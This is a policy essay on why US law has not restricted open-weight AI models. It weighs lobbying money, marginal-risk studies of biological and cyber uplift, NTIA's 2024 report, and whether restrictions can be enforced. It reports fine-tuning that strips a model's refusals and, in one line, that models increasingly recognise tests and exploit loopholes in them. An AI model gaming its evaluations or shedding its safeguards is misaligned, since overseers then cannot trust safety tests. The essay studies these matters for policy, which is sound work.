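Anthropic did not sign, and its critics assumed it wanted to protect its business. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, wrote that the company would not stop until it had crippled open source. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, said that open weights compete with Anthropic's commercial strategy.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about his main worry, an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States, because such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and never publish it. He also argued that the ban would not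 stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

Amodei did agree with the usual argument against open weights, that developers lose control of them once they are released. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. He feared that a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, whereas developing and distributing a defense takes years. He asked for tighter chip export controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

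Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails the tests. If the law let the developer release it anyway, his proposal would be a transparency rule. It would amount to a structured-access mandate if the law blocked the release and open-weight models kept failing because users can remove their safeguards. Amodei also allowed that open-weight models might pass, mentioning research that may make them safer. So his critics are wrong that he asked for a ban, but an open-weight developer could reasonably see the tests as a threat.

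Each side in this dispute accuses the other of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends rules to its own advantage. Critics of the letter think chip makers and investors are blocking safety rules to protect their profits, while critics of Anthropic think it wants such rules because they would burden its competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

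There is some evidence that closed developers have lobbied for restrictions. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration, who said that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies ask the administration to ban open-weight models. The source is anonymous and does not name the labs, so the claim does not contradict Amodei's denial. If the claim is true, well-funded companies repeatedly asked for a ban and did not get one, so open-weight developers and investors did not simply defeat a public that had no one to represent it. An explanation based on lobbying would then need to account for why the open-weight lobby was stronger.

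### Lobbying budgets and campaign money

Federal lobbying reports do not show which lobby was stronger. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which published its models' weights, reported about $24 million in 2024, but it also lobbies on privacy, competition and children's safety. The reports list a company's total spending and the subjects it lobbied on, but not the amount spent on each subject, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the $24 million was spent on lobbying about open weights.

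The record is clearer for super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Three groups account for most of the AI industry's super PAC money.

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, advocates light regulation and a single set of federal rules that would override state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles federal filings, the network raised $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, together gave $50 million, about 62% of the total. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, so much of the money is unrelated to open weights.

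Public First, its rival, wants stronger safeguards. Citation Needed's *Public First* puts spending by Public First's super PACs at $23.3 million. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. In June 2026 it told reporters that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million, but Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections.

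In September 2025, Meta announced its own super PAC to fight state AI and technology bills it considered onerous, as Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) reports. By February 2026, it had put $65 million into two such committees, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026).

| Group | Largest known donors | Money | Aim |
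|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz ($50 million), the Brockmans ($25 million) | $80.8 million raised, $37.3 million spent | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic ($20 million to the parent nonprofit, not for elections) | $23.3 million spent by its super PACs | Stronger safeguards |
| Meta's state super PACs | Meta | $65 million received | State candidates friendly to the technology industry |

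Leading the Future and Meta's super PACs did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or when the ENFORCE Act expired, so their money cannot explain either outcome. At most, it can help explain why later bills have not passed.

The money also had a poor record in elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million for or against one candidate in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Alex Bores, who co-authored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Public First spent more for Bores than Leading the Future spent against him. He lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

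In the general election, the AI networks mostly stayed away from close races. A week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races. Leading the Future's largest expense in a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. By then, Brockman had told his staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

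Donors can have influence even when they lose elections. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, on which Leading the Future modeled itself, get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of them. A member of Congress who has seen $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to regulate AI, whatever happened in South Carolina. White thinks the November 2026 results have weakened this fear, at least for cryptocurrency.

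### How to tell influence from agreement

A legislator who votes as a company wishes may have given in to pressure or may already agree with the company. It is impossible to tell which from donations alone, because donors often choose candidates who already agree with them or who are going to win anyway. White found that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Anyone who judged the effect of the money by the network's overall success rate of about 92% would greatly overestimate it.

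Changes of mind are more informative. If a legislator supported limits on open weights, met with Meta or received a donation, and then dropped the idea without new evidence, influence would be the natural explanation. For SB 1047, the most useful records would be Newsom's calendar for September 2024, the letters his office received and the drafts of his veto message. A draft in which Newsom named open source as the main problem would support the lobbying explanation, particularly if the wording came from a company's letter. Evidence that his advisers raised the objection to size thresholds before the companies did would count against the lobbying explanation.

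One can also compare similar politicians. Sixteen Assembly members voted against SB 1047 and others did not vote. If these members had received much more technology money than colleagues from the same party and similar districts who voted yes, that would suggest influence, although a careful study would also have to look at their positions before the donations.

A developer's behavior after its interests change is another test of whether its defense of open models was commercial. A developer that keeps defending them after it stops publishing weights probably believed what it said, but if it soon begins arguing that they are dangerous, its earlier defense was probably commercial. OpenAI's signature on the July letter is hard to interpret because, although it resembles continued support for open models, the company signed only after two days of public pressure.

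Lobbying probably explains why SB 1047 lost its broad shutdown duty, and it may have contributed to the veto. Its role in Congress is much less clear, because proposals there rarely became texts that anyone could lobby against. Lobbyists can also stop an idea before anyone writes it down, and no vote or filing would show it. Congressional staff who worked on plans such as the Blumenthal-Hawley framework could say whether this happened. They would know whether a draft ever included a clause on model weights and who, if anyone, asked them to remove it.

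## The explanation from weak evidence of added risk

Legislators may have left open weights alone because nobody had shown them that publishing weights adds much danger. People who give this explanation argue that a rule against publishing weights takes useful models away from researchers, hospitals and start-ups, so its supporters ought to show that it prevents some harm. The rule prevents none if an attacker can get the same help from a search engine, a textbook or a closed chatbot. On this view, the studies available in 2024 found little or no difference between AI and those alternatives, so legislators had no good reason to act.

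Many organizations made this argument to NTIA when it asked for public comments in early 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA's report, quotes more than a dozen that wanted the agency to focus on marginal risk, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla. GitHub wrote that the available evidence of such risk "does not substantiate government restrictions". Several of these companies had a commercial interest in a demanding test for restrictions, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on preventing epidemics, also thought marginal risk was important.

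### How to measure marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a six-step procedure based on how computer security experts analyze threats. Its 25 authors came mostly from universities and nonprofits, but some worked for Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face.

Suppose an official wants to assess Alder's hypothetical model, which explains how to attack power grids once cheap fine-tuning has removed its refusals. The official first identifies the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources, because a lone extortionist and a foreign army need different kinds of help. The official then considers the existing risk, meaning how likely such attacks are without any open model, and the existing defenses, such as backup control systems.

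The official does not ask what the published weights add until the fourth step. The official can compare them with older tools such as search engines, or with the same model behind an API. In the second case, the official has to check how well the API's safeguards work, since users get around those too. The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the model themselves. Finally, the official states the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

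Alder's own tests would cover only a small part of this. They show that the model gives precise instructions, but they don't show whether an attacker could have found those instructions elsewhere, or whether the grid's operators would have stopped the attack anyway.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two real cases, with opposite results.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
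|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools, some of them free | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
| Existing defenses | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own scans | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
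| Marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Users can fine-tune open models to depict a specific person, and many have |
| Ease of defense | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Platforms can remove tailored models and images, but nobody can recall the general models |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them | Misuse of models already released will continue |

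They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for fake images, so the framework does not always favor openness. They also checked seven published studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They noted that those six studies were insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, though not necessarily wrong.

Supporters of the framework sometimes forget its limits. It gives no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, and it covers only risks that people have already identified. A finding of low marginal risk is therefore not enough to decide whether a developer should release a model.

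### The biology studies available in 2024

For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) organized a hackathon in which participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The participants typed plainly malicious requests into the ordinary version of Meta's open-weight model Llama-2-70B and a "Spicy" version tuned to remove its refusals. The ordinary version mostly refused, while the Spicy version gave some participants nearly all the key information. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the models' safeguards.

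The study had no group that used only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues object that accurate information about such pathogens is already online and that the analysis leaves out the existing risk. They are right about this gap. Comparing the two versions shows what an attacker gains by removing a model's refusals, but not whether someone with the Spicy version does better than someone with a search engine.

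Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, did include a group without a chatbot. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three play attackers, from a doomsday cult to a private military company, in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023. Teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Experts in biology and security then scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9, and the researchers combined the biology and security scores into a single measure of viability.

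Plans written with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and plans written without one scored 3.52. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan was good enough to work. But with only 12 plans, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better.

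A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a chatbot. An extra team that knew a lot about language models got the highest score, 5.24, although fewer experts assessed its plan. Mouton and colleagues attribute its biology score mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature.

The RAND result is also a poor guide to the risk of open weights because it partly reflects refusals that an attacker could remove after downloading a model. One of the chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google.

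OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment that avoided this problem for some participants. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students each did five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists who had GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their results are the closest these two studies come to testing an open-weight model without safeguards.

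GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant. OpenAI warned that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects, and thought the model might well help experts find information.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that critics disputed OpenAI's statistics. OpenAI had applied a correction that raised the threshold for statistical significance, and the results would have been significant without it. Walsh also points out that both experiments tested planning or finding information, while an attacker would also have to make the weapon. A good written answer may be useless to someone who cannot do the laboratory work, though a model might also help with that work in ways neither experiment measured.

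In early 2024, legislators had no good evidence on whether language models added much biological risk. Walsh thinks RAND overstated its results when it concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack. Busy legislators were more likely to remember that conclusion than the study's sample size.

### NTIA's decision not to restrict

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights, and to recommend policy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 comments and published its report on 30 July 2024.

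NTIA counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA admitted that such risks were hard to assess with the evidence available.

NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, helped people do harm with biological and similar weapons more than what they could already find on the internet. The experiments by RAND and OpenAI didn't support so strong a claim, because they had failed to find a significant effect but hadn't shown that there was none. NTIA was more careful about cyberattacks. It thought the added risk was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill, and that help with phishing might matter most in the near term.

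NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were appropriate or that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, partly because a ban would also stop researchers from gathering evidence about open models. But NTIA recognized that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had released the dangerous model, when it would be too late to withdraw it.

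To get around the problem, NTIA wanted the government to watch closed models. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, an open one will probably be able to do it within months or years. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". Most estimates from commenters ranged from six months to a year and a half. During that time, officials would compare the closed model's abilities with thresholds set in advance. If the model crossed one, they would consider restricting weights or taking other measures.

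NTIA illustrated the idea with a grid for weapons. One axis shows how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none. The other shows how easily that person can buy the materials. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon with unregulated materials from a specialist supplier, NTIA suggested that the government consider restricting either the models or the materials. If only people with doctorates could make it, NTIA did not suggest restricting models, even when the materials are on sale in a local shop.

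The grid was only an example, and NTIA left the real thresholds to specialists. It also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note, less than six months after the plan appeared.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The evidence of uplift has become much stronger since then, at least for work done on a computer. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This precaution did not prove that the models would help, but in early 2024 OpenAI had described the effect of its best model as mild at most.

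*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers tasks that people can do on a computer, without a laboratory. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with models also beat trained experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

Laboratory results are weaker. In 2026, Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted practical tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. They estimated that access to a language model multiplied performance by about 1.4, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with ten participants, also found no significant effect. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they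 are limited evidence of how much the much stronger models of late 2026 could help a novice in the laboratory.

Experts seem to benefit too. In a 2026 test of its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to plan a catastrophic biological attack. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, though assessors did not consider even the best plans fully workable. Under NTIA's sample grid, this result would not lead to restrictions, both because the participants were experts and because they did not produce a workable weapon.

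Most of this research used closed models, so its relevance to open weights depends on how far behind open models are. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. With that lag, a closed model from mid-2025 would have an open equivalent between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2027. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei estimated that distillation can bring Chinese developers, many of whom publish their weights, to within a few months of the American frontier. By either estimate, much of NTIA's runway for 2025 models is gone.

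Some developers have tested open models for the worst case before release. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber attacks. The fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company did not consider highly dangerous in either area. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. This kind of test is much more relevant to open weights than a test of a model with its refusals in place, but it is voluntary, and the developer can publish the model whatever the result.

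In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, found that DeepSeek's best open-weight model solved fewer software and cyber tasks than the best American models. The result was reassuring about how DeepSeek ranked at the time, but the comparison did not measure how much its model helped an attacker.

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that open models posed a low marginal risk for cyberattacks in general, but they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looks less safe since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, in which closed models did the damage and open ones helped the defenders. The incident shows that models have become dangerous enough for it to matter whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights, but it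 doesn't show which side does.

Tests may also miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them.

NTIA's statement that no model offered uplift over the internet is therefore out of date, both for planning and as scientific knowledge. Its conclusion about open weights may still hold, because even strong evidence that AI is dangerous is not always evidence that open weights are more dangerous than closed ones. Scale Labs, which took part in the computer-based study of novices, reports that refusals did little to keep participants from most of the relevant information. If a closed model's safeguards barely hinder people, an attacker gains little by downloading an open model instead, and NTIA would classify the danger as a risk of AI in general. Conversely, when developers of closed models improve their safeguards,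 the marginal risk of an equally capable open model rises, even though the open model has not changed.

### How small increases add up

A serious objection to NTIA's third condition, that a risk must go beyond the risk from weights already released, is that the baseline moves each time a developer publishes a model. Small increases in risk can therefore add up without any single release meeting the condition.

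Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without any open model, and five developers release models one after another, each adding one percentage point. The first release raises the chance to 2%, and the fifth raises it to 6%. An official who compares each model with the one before it sees a one-point increase every time. The increases even seem to shrink in relative terms, because the first release doubles the risk and the fifth raises it by only 20%. If the official blocks only models that add two points or more, all five pass, and the attacker ends up six times as likely to succeed.

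The consequences depend on how many people try. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 18% to about 71%.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss shows how risk could build up over successive releases. The test found only a slight increase in risk over existing open models, which is a reasonable argument for releasing gpt-oss, but the next developer can make the same argument with gpt-oss included in the baseline.

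Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the official has no better choice. Nobody can withdraw the first four models, so blocking the fifth only lowers the attacker's chance from 6% to 5%. The last developer should not be held responsible for the harm from all five. The combined increase in risk may also be smaller than the sum of the five increases. Five models that provide the same information help an attacker hardly more than one does, and defenses may improve between releases.

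This reply works for a decision about a single model, but a legislator decides on a rule for all future models. An effective rule passed before the first release would have prevented all five points, which is five times the marginal effect of any one decision under it. A law could keep the idea of marginal risk and avoid this problem by limiting the total increase over a fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2023. Officials would still have to weigh that total against the benefits of all five models and consider whether developers outside the law's reach would have published similar models anyway.

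NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. But its test compares future models with those already released, and NTIA proposed no limit on total risk.

### Whether the evidence shaped the outcome

Weak evidence of added risk probably did influence NTIA. The agency cited it to explain its decision, described what would change its mind, and refused to rule out future restrictions. If RAND had found that chatbots made attack plans much better, NTIA would have had difficulty writing the same report. But NTIA could only advise, so legislators or other officials would still have had to act on any recommendation to restrict weights.

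Elsewhere the timing fits badly. The Blumenthal-Hawley licensing framework was already behind schedule when RAND and OpenAI published their results in January 2024. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act almost unanimously that May, although the best-known experiments on biological weapons, one of the risks the bill covered, had found no significant effect. California's legislature passed SB 1047 a month after NTIA's report. Legislators who voted on these bills were mostly willing to act on a risk that nobody had measured well. (Governor Newsom's call for empirical analysis in his veto of SB 1047 was about AI regulation in general.)

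Weak evidence does not seem to have been the main obstacle to a mandate. In 2025, the results of companies' own tests were becoming more worrying, but the Trump administration still left the choice between open and closed release to developers.

Fake sexual images are an even better test, because Kapoor and colleagues found clear evidence of considerable marginal risk from open models as early as 2024. Congress responded with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which punishes people who publish such images and makes platforms remove them. There was a practical reason not to restrict the weights of the models that produce the images, since the models were already widespread and many could run on a phone. Even so, Congress had strong evidence of harm from open models and did not restrict access to them.

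NTIA's presentation of its findings also suggests that evidence was not the only consideration. NTIA (2024) found too little evidence to decide either way, but it headlined its press release *NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation* and described the recommendations there as "embracing openness". In the report, it also appealed to a long American tradition of supporting wide access to digital technology. That is a respectable reason to favor open weights, but it is a policy preference and does not follow from the experiments.

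The same evidence could have supported the opposite policy. Özcan and colleagues think developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. Under that rule, the inconclusive studies of 2024 would have counted against publishing the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma": governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. NTIA put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, so weak evidence of added risk was enough to keep weights legal to publish, but the experiments could not show who should bear that burden. American free speech law might have required much the same approach if courts treated weights as speech.

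## The explanation from unenforceability once weights spread

Even legislators who were convinced of the danger may have thought that a rule about weights could not work. A model is a file that is easy to copy. After one leak, or one release in a country without such a rule, anyone can get the model, and only law-abiding people go without it. The AI reporter Tony Peng says that a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", a claim that MacCarthy (2026) quotes and disputes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. An article in Just Security makes a similar case against export controls on open models, arguing that they would end open access by requiring developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

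This argument combines three claims that need separate answers: that nobody can recall published weights, that a government cannot stop its own developers from publishing them, and that it cannot enforce its laws against foreign developers.

### The LLaMA leak

People who think a rule would fail usually point to the leak of LLaMA, which Meta had given only to approved researchers under a noncommercial license. About a week after Meta announced the model, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of it, which let people download the model from each other's computers instead of from a central site. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the incident the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

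Meta did not deny the leak. It sent takedown requests calling the copies copyright infringement, and the big hosting sites cooperated. GitHub took a copy offline, and Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. But people who had already downloaded the weights kept them. According to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023), supporters of open research hoped the leak would push developers to build safeguards, and Meta said it would keep sharing its research.

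Three months later, Senator Blumenthal's office published the letter in which he and Hawley told Meta that open models, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". LLaMA is good evidence for that. It is poor evidence that a structured-access mandate would fail, because Meta had not used structured access. It had sent the file to outsiders. If the researchers had used LLaMA on Meta's computers, none of them would have had a copy to leak. (A thief or an employee could still have taken one from Meta itself.)

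The takedown requests also depended on Meta wanting the copies removed. When a developer publishes a model on purpose, no copyright owner objects, so a government would need its own legal power to make hosts delete it.

### Recalling weights after publication

Published weights come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* explains why inspection would not help much either. A company can run a downloaded model in a data center with no internet connection, where regulators cannot see which model it is using. Companies also fine-tune, compress and distill models, and mix in their own data, until it is hard to say where the original model ends and a new one begins.

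MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a ban on dangerous models would still be worth having. Governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images even though some people break those laws. MacCarthy argues that an attacker would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law applies to all of these companies.

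It is too optimistic to expect a law to stop model weights from spreading, since LLaMA's spread through torrents. But the largest models need expensive hardware, so many people who had the weights would still have to rent computers to run them. Most businesses would obey the law, and many casual users would give up.

How much a ban achieves once weights have spread depends on the harm. Many people each do some of the damage from fraud or fake sexual images, so a ban that deters most of them prevents much of it. But it takes only one determined group with a copy of the weights to release a pandemic virus.

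### Stopping domestic developers from publishing

A government may still be able to prevent publication in the first place. Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, and officials know who they are. Publication is also hard to hide, because the file is meant to be found by strangers. Alder, the hypothetical company whose model can help attack power grids, would not risk its offices, investors and bank account to post a file that newspapers would trace back to it. Large American developers obey even sudden orders, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it switched off two models worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to them.

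A structured access mandate would be harder to enforce if someone stole the weights, if a developer moved abroad, or if training became so cheap that hundreds of companies could reach a dangerous level of capability. Cheaper training would have this effect gradually. None of these difficulties made it impractical to regulate a few American companies between 2023 and 2026. Even after a theft, the mandate would still work for every model that had not been stolen.

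### Export law and published weights

The legal obstacles at home are more serious. Export controls could in principle cover publication, but the US regulations do not apply to most published information (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*). So a developer can take a model out of the controls by letting anyone download and share it.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, had this effect. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required a license to export a closed model's weights to any country if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it did not control open-weight models. Alder's model, at 2 × 10^26 operations, was above the threshold, so Alder would have needed a license to send the weights privately to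 one hospital in Brazil, but not to publish them worldwide.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from this result. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says the Biden administration accepted it because nobody can contain open-weight models after publication. The Commerce Department's own reason was that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish outweighed the risks. If the department meant what it wrote, it had not given up on enforcement.

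The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. In July 2026, Commerce was still not enforcing the control on closed weights.

Commerce could narrow the exclusion for published material, because the exclusion is in the department's own regulations. The government did this in the 1990s for encryption software, which stayed under control even after it was published. The ENFORCE Act might have given Commerce clearer authority to do the same for AI. So the exclusion explains why existing export law did not stop anyone from publishing weights, but it would not have prevented a new law.

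### The free-speech argument from encryption

The controls on encryption are the closest precedent, and opponents of restrictions on weights like to cite them. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) remembers a T-shirt that came with a CD of the operating system OpenBSD about 25 years ago, with the complete source code of an encryption program printed on the back. A programmer had written the code in Germany because US law would have treated it as a weapon if it had been written in America. Weeraman thinks the controls achieved little, since strong encryption was already available abroad and the controls only held back American sellers and their foreign customers.

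The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks. A good programmer in any country could write an encryption program alone, and some did, but a frontier model takes a large company and many chips. Whether a foreign equivalent exists therefore depends on the decisions of a few developers and, in some cases, their governments.

The court cases were also less decisive than people remember, and the cryptographers won largely because the government changed its policy. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. It held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning that people needed the government's permission before they could speak. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Later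 that year, the appeals court in *Junger v. Daley* recognized source code as speech but sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the controls.

It is also unclear whether weights are like source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly function as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". On that view, a court would apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass.

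Vagle wrote in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026) that it was still an open question whether weights are speech, and that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible advice, because a licensing law with clear standards, short deadlines and a right to go to court has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than a broad ban, even if judges decide that weights are speech.

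Doubts about enforcement could also matter in court. If a law restricts speech, the government generally has to show that the restriction would reduce the harm it targets. Alder's lawyers would point out that people could download an equally capable foreign model, and argue that restricting Alder's speech therefore did little to reduce that harm.

### Foreign developers and the possible chokepoints

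American law has little direct power over a company that trains and publishes its model abroad. It can only pressure the company or the businesses that distribute and run its models. The chokepoints in Khawam's argument are places to apply that pressure. In 2026 officials and commentators discussed roughly three: model hosts, chips and access to trade.

Hosts are the easiest to regulate because many of the important ones are American. Officials drafted an executive order that would have made US companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. They paused it over worries about its effect on the market, then revived the idea in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that miss their aims, but it also describes companies that provide access to models as well placed to deal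 with misuse. Regulating hosts would affect businesses more than hackers, who can get the weights through torrents.

Chips matter earlier, when a developer trains the model. The AI Diffusion Rule was an attempt to extend American control through them. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the rule also covered closed weights that companies produced abroad with chips based on US technology. Congress could in principle apply the same condition to open weights. But a foreign developer that already has its chips could ignore it, and the United States would then need another way to punish that developer.

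The trade measures include the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that limits what foreign companies can buy from American suppliers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" too, according to a September 2026 article in Lawfare. Such threats may deter a developer that sells to American customers from publishing a dangerous model, but a developer that already does without American chips and customers has little to lose.

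These measures can deter a developer from publishing its next model or make a model inconvenient to use, but they cannot recall one already published. The sources Axios quoted in July seemed to be trying to discourage use. They hoped procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure would persuade American companies to drop Chinese models without a formal ban.

The Chinese government could stop its developers much more directly. Uren reported in July 2026 that it was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for openness in a speech that month but also for security and control, and thinks China has not yet decided how to balance them. MacCarthy wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on dangerous models, and thinks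 it would have more leverage if it required every model, open or closed, to pass American safety checks before being sold in the United States.

### What a delay is worth

If foreign developers keep publishing weights, an American ban can only delay access until one of them releases an equally capable model. How long that takes depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures this gap regularly, most recently in *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a separate estimate by the UK AI Security Institute.

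| Published | Abilities compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General index (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General index (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber (UK AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, another LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag on a public index could therefore mean a true lag of nearly eight months.

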